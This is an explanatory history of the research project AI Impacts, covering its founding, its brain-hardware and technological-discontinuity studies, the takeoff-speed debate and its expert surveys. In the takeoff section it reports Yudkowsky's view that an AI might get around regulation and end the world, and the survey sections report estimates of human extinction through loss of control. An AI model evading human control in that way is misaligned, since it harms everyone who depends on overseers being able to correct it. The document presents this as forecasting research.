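# The founding of AI Impacts by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano

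## How and why did Grace and Christiano start AI Impacts?

AI Impacts is a small research project that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014. It gathers evidence on when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive, how quickly the change will come and how it will affect society. The project publishes web pages on single questions, blog posts, and surveys of AI researchers. According to its wiki, AI Impacts is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

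In the spring of 2014 Grace was a research assistant at MIRI, with a background in philosophy, economics and human ecology. Christiano was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on algorithms and quantum computing. He had a mathematics degree from MIT and had competed for the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He was also a research associate at MIRI and an adviser to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work.

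The project's central term is human-level AI, which AI Impacts' *Clarifying concepts* (2014) defines as "AI which can reproduce everything a human can do, approximately". A machine meets this definition if it is at least as good as a human at roughly everything. The word "approximately" allows for exceptions, such as a few customers who insist on human waiters. Being worth as much as a worker is not enough, since companies already pay more for some machines than for a person. A microscope would pass that test, though it has no agency and does not shape anyone's future. A machine would probably be far better than humans at many things by the time it met the definition, so AI Impacts warns that the effects people predict from human-level AI may begin before anything technically qualifies.

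AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as human level. Ben Pace, writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes them from "takeoff speeds", which describe how fast things move once human-level AI exists. AI Impacts has worked on both.

### Christiano's case for cause prioritization

The project grew out of cause prioritization, which is research into which broad areas of charitable work do the most good. Christiano advocated this research, and Grace interviewed him about it by email on 26 March 2014. *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (Christiano and Grace, 2014) reproduces the exchange word for word. Stafforini's undated interview, *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, introduces Christiano as a graduate student at Berkeley, so it comes from about the same period.

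Christiano told Stafforini that he would not be surprised if the charity he picked in ten years did several times more good than the one he would pick now. He argued that someone who believes this should usually save their money and give it later or, better still, pay for research that helps donors learn faster. He thought there was room for more of this research because total spending on it was small. He made an exception for direct projects that teach donors something they can share, but he was not much interested in scaling up a health programme that already worked.

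Christiano argued that saving to give later can do more good, even though good done early compounds. His example was a cash transfer to a poor family. The return is very high at first, but as the benefit spreads over more people, its growth slows to that of the world economy, which is lower than the interest on savings. The high initial return multiplies the gift only once, and a donor who waits a year still gets it. To use invented figures, suppose $100 quickly becomes $300 worth of benefit, which then grows at 3% a year, while savings earn 5%. Giving now yields $309 worth of benefit after a year. Saving for a year and then giving yields three times $105, or $315.

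He dealt more briefly with the worry that today's problems will be gone. He saw no sign of this, and thought the world's present problems had larger long-term consequences than those of 200 years ago. He took more seriously the worry that well-informed donors will multiply and use up the best opportunities, though he suspected that people overestimate how fast this happens. A group that starts with 0.1% of all philanthropic spending and increases its share by 20% a year would account for all of it in about forty years, so growth that fast must be rare.

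The weak point is the opening guess that ten more years would teach donors so much. Stafforini offered some support for it. The effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time) he could think of with long giving records had all once backed causes they now thought much worse. But this was an impression about a few people, who may have changed their minds without getting closer to the truth. Christiano told Grace that his views on all these questions rested largely on a priori reasoning, which made him "very hesitant to speak authoritatively about them".

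Christiano spent more time on method with Grace. Judging how promising a cause is means deciding whom to consult, how to combine differing opinions, how much confidence to expect and when to stop. Christiano thought people get good at these choices by making many and seeing what works. He expected this know-how to be the main benefit of early research, and better spending to follow. It was also part of his case for studying causes before charities. Judging one charity well takes deep knowledge of its field, which is hard to acquire, and there are too many charities to judge many of them that way. Findings about a whole field stay useful for longer and to more people.

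Grace also asked where money for prioritization would do the most good. Christiano recommended choosing small questions that bear on how promising particular causes are, and carefully compiling the empirical evidence and expert opinion on each. The larger aim was to build shared knowledge that people could use to compare causes. He thought the main problem was that the research was not yet good enough. He rejected the idea that funders would ignore the results, and was confident that at least a few million dollars a year would go to whichever causes good arguments supported.

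AI Impacts seems to work much as this advice recommends. It takes small questions, gathers data and expert opinion on each, and publishes the answers for anyone to use. The advice may have shaped its design, but that is an inference. Christiano doesn't describe a project with Grace in either interview, and he mentions AI only in passing, as one of several subjects whose arguments had already influenced effective altruists and still needed working out. The influence could also have run the other way, since Grace and Christiano may already have been trying to rank causes by March 2014, and he was perhaps reporting what he had learned from that work. Breaking a hard question into easier ones is also common advice, so Grace hardly needed to get it from him.

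### From ranking causes to a web of pages

According to its recruitment page, AI Impacts began as an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes through structured arguments and repeated discussion. The founders saw how little research or writing existed on AI risk, even though many decisions, including their own, depended on it and there seemed to be plenty of useful work to do. They turned to AI and, at the same time, replaced the "fragile" structured argument with a more forgiving "knowledge web".

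That account dates from years later and already places Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists among the organisations that started in 2021. It does not include the date of the experiment, the causes compared or their ranking. It also does not explain the word "fragile", so the following example is a guess at what the problem was.

A structured argument that a donor should fund work on AI before work on global health might have three premises: human-level AI will probably arrive within fifty years, it will arrive suddenly, and work done beforehand will help. A reader who doubts that it will arrive suddenly can't reach the conclusion through this argument, even if they accept the other two premises. A reader who gives each premise an independent 80% chance of being true ends up with only about 51% for all three together. And whenever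 someone rewords a premise, someone else has to check that the conclusion still follows.

In a knowledge web, the question of how suddenly technologies improve has its own page, with evidence and an answer. The page is useful to readers with no interest in ranking charities, and other pages can draw on it. When a critic finds a mistake, the writers correct that page and then check the pages that depend on it. Grace (2022), in *Why work at AI Impacts?*, described this structure as a set of trees. The large questions that bear on decisions are at the root, and the small, answerable ones are the leaves. Each page ideally states its conclusion at the top and gives the reasoning below.

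A conclusion in such a tree that rests on five other pages can still be wrong because of an error in any of them. Grace has acknowledged that many of the trees were still "very incomplete" in 2022, eight years in. She also told Daniel Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that outsiders find the answers to low-level questions hard to use unless they are working on the large questions themselves. Her example of a low-level question was whether there were fairly good cotton gins just before Eli Whitney's. Donors can't learn what to do from a page about cotton gins, as they could from a finished argument.

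According to the project's "about" page, Grace started it because she was curious about where AI would lead and guessed that others were too. The closest Christiano came to stating a motive was the general case he made in the two interviews. The page's statement of aims describes public discussion of AI's long-term effects as "highly fragmented and of limited credibility", and includes the hope that clearer views would improve estimates of what money spent on AI does for society. So the founders were in effect still working on cause prioritization, having picked one cause and begun to gather the facts needed to rank it.

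### The launch in 2014 and the new site of 2015

The first website went up in the summer of 2014. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* includes an entry from the site's activity log showing that Grace edited a page on predictions of human-level AI timelines on 4 July. It also quotes MIRI's 1 September newsletter, which announced that Christiano and Grace had launched a new site with many analyses of AI's long-term future.

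A bibliography entry on Stafforini's website and the EA Forum's page on AI Impacts both date *MIRI's September Newsletter* (Muehlhauser 2014) to 1 July 2014. That cannot be right, because Muehlhauser, who signed the newsletter as MIRI's executive director, thanks donors in it for completing a fundraising drive on 15 August. Timelines Wiki dates the launch of AI Impacts to August, which fits a September announcement. The firmer evidence shows only that the site existed in some form by 4 July and that MIRI had announced it by 1 September.

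The page that defines human-level AI is dated 23 January 2014, two months before Grace's interview with Christiano. If that date is right, the founders were writing about AI while they were still discussing how to compare causes. But the year could be an error for 2015, since MIRI helped move the old content to a new platform around January 2015, within two weeks of the corrected date. The 2014 date is therefore too uncertain to show that the project started earlier.

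The site moved to a new platform because a donor gave MIRI money specifically to improve it. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website*, posted on 11 January 2015, does not name the donor or the amount. It credits the original site to Christiano, a "frequent MIRI collaborator", and Grace, a part-time MIRI researcher, and reports that MIRI worked with them to move the old pages to a sturdier platform and improve some of the content.

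Two days earlier, Grace (2015) had introduced the new site and the two ideas behind it in *The AI Impacts Blog*. The first is that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter. It matters a great deal whether people have seven years to prepare or seventy, and whether the transition takes a week or a decade. The kind of AI matters too, since copies of human brains running on computers would call for different preparations than minds designed by engineers. The second idea is that existing data and reasoning can substantially improve people's guesses about these details. Researchers can track progress in parts of AI, estimate how much computing hardware the human brain is equivalent to, and measure how extra labour affects software.

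Few people would dispute the first idea, but the second was less certain. Someone could agree that seven years and seventy call for different plans and still doubt that any amount of data could show which to expect. Grace's post lists the kinds of evidence available without arguing that they are enough, and the project was in effect a test of whether they were.

Grace then showed how the work would go, using a chain of four questions. The first was whether AI will pass human level in a sudden spurt or by small steps. That depends partly on whether AI software often makes discontinuous progress, meaning jumps well above its earlier trend. To judge that, it helps to know when technologies in general make such jumps, and one way to find out is to ask why explosives did so with nuclear weapons. A researcher can look up that history. A spurt in AI becomes slightly more likely if AI shares the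 cause of the jump in explosives, and slightly less likely if it doesn't.

The post describes the site as "something like a (brief) encyclopedia of semi-original AI forecasting research", whose pages the authors meant to keep revising. In line with the project's older purpose, the site was meant to help people decide, among other things, whether preparing for AI deserves priority over the world's other problems. In a LessWrong post, *AI Impacts project*, Grace called the site "a thing with Paul Christiano" and admitted that it covered only a small fraction of the questions readers might have, which made it suitable for "particularly risk-tolerant or topic-neutral reference consumers". When a commenter took the copyright notice for a legal trap, Grace explained that she and Christiano were giving up their own rights to the content so that anyone could use it, much like Wikipedia's.

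The introductory post names only Grace as its author, but its last line lists both founders as AI Impacts' current authors. Grace's post on the project's main site includes that line twice, once with each name first, so the order probably means nothing. The line does not identify who wrote which pages.

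## What did the early work find about computer hardware and sudden technological jumps?

The January 2015 list of things worth measuring included the computing power of the brain and sudden jumps in technology. AI Impacts published work on both within months. Estimating the brain's computing power helps to show when human-level AI might become affordable, and studying sudden jumps helps to show how much warning people would get.

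### The brain in TEPS

Earlier estimates of the brain's power mostly used FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which measure how fast a computer calculates. AI Impacts tried TEPS, or traversed edges per second, which measure how fast information moves inside a computer. In the TEPS test, a computer builds a large random network of points and links, then searches outward from a starting point. Its score is the number of links it follows each second.

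*Brain performance in TEPS* argues for this measure on the grounds that moving information may be what limits a brain. Communication takes up a growing share of the cost of computers as they get larger, because a computer with twice as many processors needs more than twice as many connections for them all to exchange data quickly. The brain is also a large machine, and AI Impacts estimated that it uses at least 10% of its energy on communication, which evolution would probably have cut if it were of little use. Communication is also easier to count than computation, because nearly all long-distance signals in the brain are spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons fire, whereas nobody knows how many "operations" a neuron performs. High energy use doesn't prove that communication is the bottleneck, though, and AI Impacts claimed only that this was plausible.

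The TEPS test can't be run on a brain, so AI Impacts estimated a score by treating the brain as a network, with neurons as the points and synapses (the junctions between neurons) as the links. It multiplied the number of synapses, 180 to 320 trillion, by the number of times a neuron fires each second, 0.1 to 2, to get 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. IBM's Sequoia, the record holder at the time, scored 23 trillion. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) therefore estimated that the brain was between equal to Sequoia and thirty times as powerful. ScienceAlert's headline, *Your brain is still 30 times more powerful than the best supercomputers*, gave only the top of that range.

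Most of the uncertainty comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20 between the low and high estimates, while the synapse count varies by a factor of less than two. The calculation requires the rate at which synapses carry signals, but this was too hard to find, so AI Impacts used the rate at which neurons fire. If the busiest neurons have the most synapses, the true figure is higher. The estimate also leaves out communication inside neurons and treats one spike as equal to one link followed. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, while the test's network has up to two trillion points with about 32 each. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links.

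AI Impacts put the price of a billion TEPS at $0.26 an hour. The brain's 18,000 to 640,000 billion TEPS would therefore cost $4,680 to $166,400 an hour, which AI Impacts rounded to $4,700 and $170,000. (Dividing the rounded top price by $0.26 gives about 650,000 billion, slightly above the actual estimate.)

AI Impacts then estimated when the price would fall to $100 an hour, roughly the cost of a well-paid person. It assumed that a dollar would buy ten times as many TEPS every four years, which Grace called a "fairly wild guess". At that rate, the price would take 4 × log₁₀(47), or 6.7, years to fall 47-fold from the low estimate and 12.9 years to fall 1,700-fold from the high one. Counting from 2015, it would reach $100 an hour between 2022 and 2028.

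Grace signed the blog post alone, and the longer page has no byline. A footnote on that page attributes an opinion to "one author" and refers to that person as "he", so Grace probably had at least one male co-author. ScienceAlert, drawing on an interview Grace gave to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, credits the calculations to her and "her colleague Paul Christiano". Its details are not fully reliable, since it also places Christiano at Carnegie Mellon University, while other sources say he was studying at Berkeley. Together, the footnote and the ScienceAlert credit make it likely that Christiano worked on the estimate, but they don't show which parts were his.

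### Enough hardware for what?

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects estimates from 10^12 to 10^28, a range of ten thousand trillion times, while the top of the TEPS range is only about 36 times the bottom. This comparison overstates the advantage of TEPS, because the FLOPS figures come from many people who were answering different questions. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take 10^18 FLOPS if copying the spiking of neurons is enough, and 10^25 if the simulation must include their metabolism. Eric Drexler estimated that matching the brain's basic abilities by any method would take less than 10^15. The TEPS range comes from a single method and doesn't account for the chance that one of its assumptions is wrong. AI Impacts also converted the TEPS range to FLOPS, using the ratio between the two measures in eight supercomputers, and got roughly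 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

The main objection to all these figures is that a computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software. Grace allowed for this by forecasting that human-level AI should be replacing well-paid people at $100 an hour *if* the hardware were enough. Developing the software may also take much more computing than running it, so a machine big enough to run a human-level program could be far too small to find or train it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), published in 2018, notes that searching for a design seems to take more computing than training a system, and training more than running one.

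One possible reply is that the software is nearly ready. AI Impacts lists the view that deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, may already be the right method and may need only adjustment and more hardware. If so, the date when hardware becomes cheap enough is a good guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Otherwise, it shows only when the cost of running such a system stops being an obstacle.

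A later estimate suggests that this obstacle may already be gone. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* concludes that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough to match the brain, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". It lists a chip capable of up to 10^14 FLOPS at about $10,000. Ten of them would cost $100,000, or less than $4 an hour over three years, before electricity. On that estimate, enough hardware to match the brain cost well below $100 an hour some years before 2026. But the report also gives up to a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOPS, a million times as much, so the hardware question remains open in 2026.

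### How to measure a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* covers two kinds of trend. For one that rises by a fixed amount each year:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly gain − years since the last value

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

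An exponential trend multiplies by a fixed factor each year, so the calculation uses logarithms:

jump in years = log(new value ÷ last value) ÷ log(yearly growth factor) − years since the last value

AI Impacts records jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges it a clear break from an established trend. This excludes cases where the earlier data were so sparse or noisy that a surprise was expected.

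AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* covers the most striking case. It compares explosive power per kilogram, with TNT counted as 1. Explosives went from 0.5 in the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942, which is 1.89 doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 605 years. The bomb of 1945 scored about 4,500, another 11.25 doublings, which would have taken about 6,800 years at the old rate. AI Impacts rounds this to 7,000. Grace (2015) had already expressed the jump in doublings in one of the blog's first posts, on 9 January 2015.

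This number depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through the same two points makes the jump about 3.8 million years. The number also depends on how slowly explosives had been improving. If their power had been doubling every two years, the same bomb would have been only about 20 years ahead. The measure therefore gives small numbers for fast-moving fields, which matters when applying it to AI. An AI trend that doubled every year would need a jump of about a thousandfold to reach the ten-year minimum.

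Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimated that the early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 with development included, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT (all in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough because the nuclear price covers the whole bomb, while the TNT price covers only the explosive.

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and sees no obvious equivalent in AI. It rejects the explanation that the jump happened because a nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of material to start a chain reaction. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, so even if bombs had grown steadily stronger from then until 1945, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the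 old rate.

### Thirty-eight trends

AI Impacts couldn't tell from one case how common such jumps are, so it looked for more. It gathered about ninety suggestions, some from Facebook and Quora and some through a reward scheme that, according to Discover, offered $50 to $500 for a strong example. Researchers followed up the ones they could find data for. By 2020 they had studied 38 trends, including the size of ships, deaths from syphilis and the strength of chess programs.

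Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
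- a superconductor that worked at a record high temperature

Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Five produced clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 often produced jumps of more than a hundred years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for these to be very surprising.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large robust jump. The researchers had gone looking for jumps, so this is not the chance of finding one in a randomly chosen technology. If only 5% of technologies had a large jump, but those were ten times as likely to be included, about a third of the collection would have one. On the study's main page, which it kept updating until 2021, AI Impacts (2015) calls the result a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. Poor records could also hide some jumps, so the upper bound is not strict.

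Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any given year. Large jumps, robust or not, appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six that tracked roughly what the product was for. Only two of the trends concerned AI. Chess programs showed no jump of ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, an image-recognition system, was not a jump of that size either, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

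The first nonstop transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aircraft improved year by year, but none could cross the ocean without stopping until 1919, when one crossed about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. The speed record for the crossing jumped by about 350 years' worth of progress at the old rate. Grace found a similar pattern in ballistic missiles, and thought someone watching rockets improve could have predicted that jump.

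The main page lists Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as primary authors and thanks "many other researchers" without naming them. Neither that page nor Grace's post credits Christiano, though he may have helped with the early cases.

### Will AI arrive gradually?

Christiano's documented contribution to this subject is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on his own blog, which argued that AI will probably transform the world gradually. He reasoned that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so a slightly worse AI, with nearly as large an effect, should come before an extremely powerful one. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Calling this view "slow" is confusing, because on this view AI changes the world before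 the most powerful systems exist.

AI Impacts had published its page on jumps near AGI on 23 February 2018, the day before the essay. It noted that large jumps are rare in other technologies, then examined eleven arguments that AI would be different and found none convincing. One argument was that continuous technical progress might cross a threshold where its value suddenly leaps. AI Impacts responded with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Bullet speed might therefore jump without a jump in value for money, much as seems to have happened with nuclear weapons.

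The essay and the page also address the argument from human evolution. Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, though little evolutionary time separates them, which suggests that a small improvement in a mind can have enormous effects. Christiano and AI Impacts both replied that evolution did not select for the things humans now excel at, whereas AI developers will aim for usefulness all along. The page is unsigned and does not mention Christiano. When he announced the essay, he directed readers to AI Impacts on the same topic and called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the historical pattern he relied on. So he knew of AI Impacts' work on the question, but this doesn't show that he wrote any of it.

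Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, responded to the essay in September 2021, in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that weaker versions usually come first but argued that they need not have much effect. A nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed an hour before the first one that could, but it was useless as a power source. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human impact. In his view, evolution's different aims don't explain this away, because the human case shows that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to limit early AI's effect on the economy, so output could stay on trend until an AI powerful enough to get around those barriers ended the world.

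Christiano replied later that month that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work. He argued that the more people have searched a field, the more work it should take to do much better, and he saw this as a strong pattern in large industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. The AI Impacts data partly support him, since the measures closest to a product's purpose had no large jumps, but six trends are a very small sample. His reply also addresses only half of the objection, because AI could improve steadily and still have little effect on the measure people are watching, as aircraft did before 1919. Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

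Gradual change could also be quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

As of December 2026, world output has not doubled in four years, let alone in one, so Christiano's prediction is still open.

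## What did AI Impacts learn from expert predictions about AI?

AI Impacts also collected expert predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. It started with old polls and published predictions, and from 2016 its researchers ran their own surveys.

### Old polls

The oldest poll, which AI Impacts (2015) described on 9 January of that year, dates from 1972. Donald Michie reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, though it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Roughly similar numbers estimated that machines would match human intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years, and in more than 50 years. They also disagreed about whether the risk of an AI "takeover" was negligible or substantial, and far fewer called it overwhelming.

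Michie's poll counts against early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet proved wrong. That shows only that the respondents were not very optimistic, because a fifty-year forecast can't be refuted in its first forty years. The fifty-year predictions expired in 2022 without human-level AI, so only the respondents who said "more than 50 years" can still be right.

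A later poll was more optimistic. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them expected human-level AI within the coming decades. But people who think human-level AI is two centuries away are unlikely to work on it or attend a conference about it, so a poll taken there will tend to find early dates. A machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki lists this possible optimism among the problems AI Impacts found when it reviewed twelve surveys from 1972 to 2016. The surveys also defined human-level AI and phrased the question differently.

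Published predictions, such as those in a dataset MIRI had compiled, may be biased in a similar way, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce a date than people who expect it to take a long time.

### Three surveys of machine learning researchers

One way to reduce this bias is to invite everyone who publishes in the field to take part, whatever they think about its future. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) did this in May and June 2016 by writing to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts wrote the paper with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who worked at Oxford and Yale.

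They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than AI Impacts' usual definition of human-level AI, which only requires a machine to match people at roughly everything. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used an even weaker definition, a machine that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

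Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how the probability rises with time, and then averaged the curves:

average probability by year *t* = (sum of all respondents' probabilities for year *t*) ÷ (number of respondents)

The headline date is the year when the average probability reaches 50%. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives 10%, the headline date is 2050, though neither thinks the chance by then is 50%.

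AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. In 2022 it invited a random half of the authors who had published at the same two conferences the year before. In 2023 it invited authors from six publication venues and offered each participant $50. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 results in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published a journal version under the same title, which also covers the 2022 survey.

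| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for AI doing all tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The wider range of venues in the 2023 survey doesn't seem to explain the shift, because authors from the two original conferences answered much as everyone else did. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and respondents may have been reacting to it. Such a large change in so short a time means at least one of the two forecasts was a poor guide.

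The forecasts have also moved later. In 2019 Zhang, by then working with a different group, surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported that the respondents' combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

Grace is the first author of all the AI Impacts survey papers. Her co-authors for the 2022 survey were Zach Stein-Perlman, Ben Weinstein-Raun and Salvatier. The questionnaire for *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists her as the person in control of participants' data. The 2023 preprint has seven authors and the journal paper has nine. Christiano is not an author of any of these papers, nor is he among the more than forty people the journal paper thanks by name.

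### How the wording changed the dates

In 2016, the researchers who answered about tasks gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Those who answered about jobs gave even odds that machines could do every job better and more cheaply within 122 years. These forecasts, shown in the last two columns of the table, should nearly agree, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap of 77 years grew to 104 in 2022 and then shrank to 69 in 2023.

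Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates when asked about jobs than when asked about tasks. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about jobs had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their final answer later. They may also have been predicting when employers would actually replace everyone, although the instructions were to consider only what was possible.

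A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of an event happening, while the rest gave the chance of it happening within a fixed number of years. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both. In 2023, the answers from people who named years implied a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks within 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who gave probabilities. AI Impacts has no evidence that one method is more accurate, so it weights them equally. Its date of 2047 is in effect a compromise between 2040 and 2057.

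The compromise leaves out the answers about jobs. Grace admitted this when she announced the 2022 results, in a post that Stein-Perlman (2022) shared as *2022 AI expert survey results*. She wrote that the headline date "biasedly" omitted a similar question that had produced much later estimates.

AI Impacts also tried a third approach, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, rather than asking for a date. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 25 years at that pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the answers about tasks than to those about jobs. But each projection covers only one research area, and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

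Predictions also varied by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to do all tasks in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it to take 74 years. Seniority and citation counts did not predict respondents' answers.

Grace and colleagues count the wording effects as evidence against their own forecasts. They warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, and that answers this far apart can't all be near the truth. They still think that people who know the technology are among the best placed to guess, and that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. But averaging helps only when the errors differ. If a question pushes everyone towards a later date, a larger sample won't remove that bias.

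### The extinction results and their critics

In January 2024 news reports announced that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts had put the question in three ways, each to a random group. Its wiki page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives these results:

| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
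| Humans' inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second, yet its median was twice as high. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

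Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that many came from the "AI-doomer" point of view, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

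Dietterich was right about one of the main questions, which asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if such machines existed. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. But the three extinction questions in the table did not assume the machines would exist, and their medians were the same or higher. His other complaint applies to all of these questions. Respondents did not have to justify their numbers, and he doubted that most had analysed the risk carefully.

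Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He objected that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Grace replied that it was worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers took the danger seriously. Some critics also suspected that the project's funders, who had ties to effective altruism, had influenced the questions. Grace answered that she had written a case against the view that AI will drive humans extinct.

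Other objections concerned who replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she had. She was partly right, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as invitees in general. But 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents, so having too few of them hardly changed the result. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and comparing senior and junior authors can't address that objection.

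Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, criticized a widely repeated claim for relying on a question with a 4% response rate. The figure fits the 2022 survey, in which 162 of the roughly 4,300 people invited answered the question about losing control. But 738 people took that survey, and most of them never saw this question because AI Impacts gave each participant a random selection of questions. Random selection makes a result less precise but doesn't bias it, so the response rate that matters for bias is the 17% who took the survey.

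Nonresponse still leaves room for a large error. In 2023, 15% of invited researchers replied, and 58% of those gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share among all those invited could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the researchers who didn't reply would have given that high a chance, to 94%, if all of them would have.

Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the people who answered their survey differed from those who didn't. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people had little reason to accept or refuse because of their views on extinction. The share of industry researchers among respondents was 61% of their share among people who didn't reply, and for women the figure was 66%. Only 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that people deeply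 worried about AI dominated the sample, but respondents could still have held different opinions from otherwise similar people who didn't reply.

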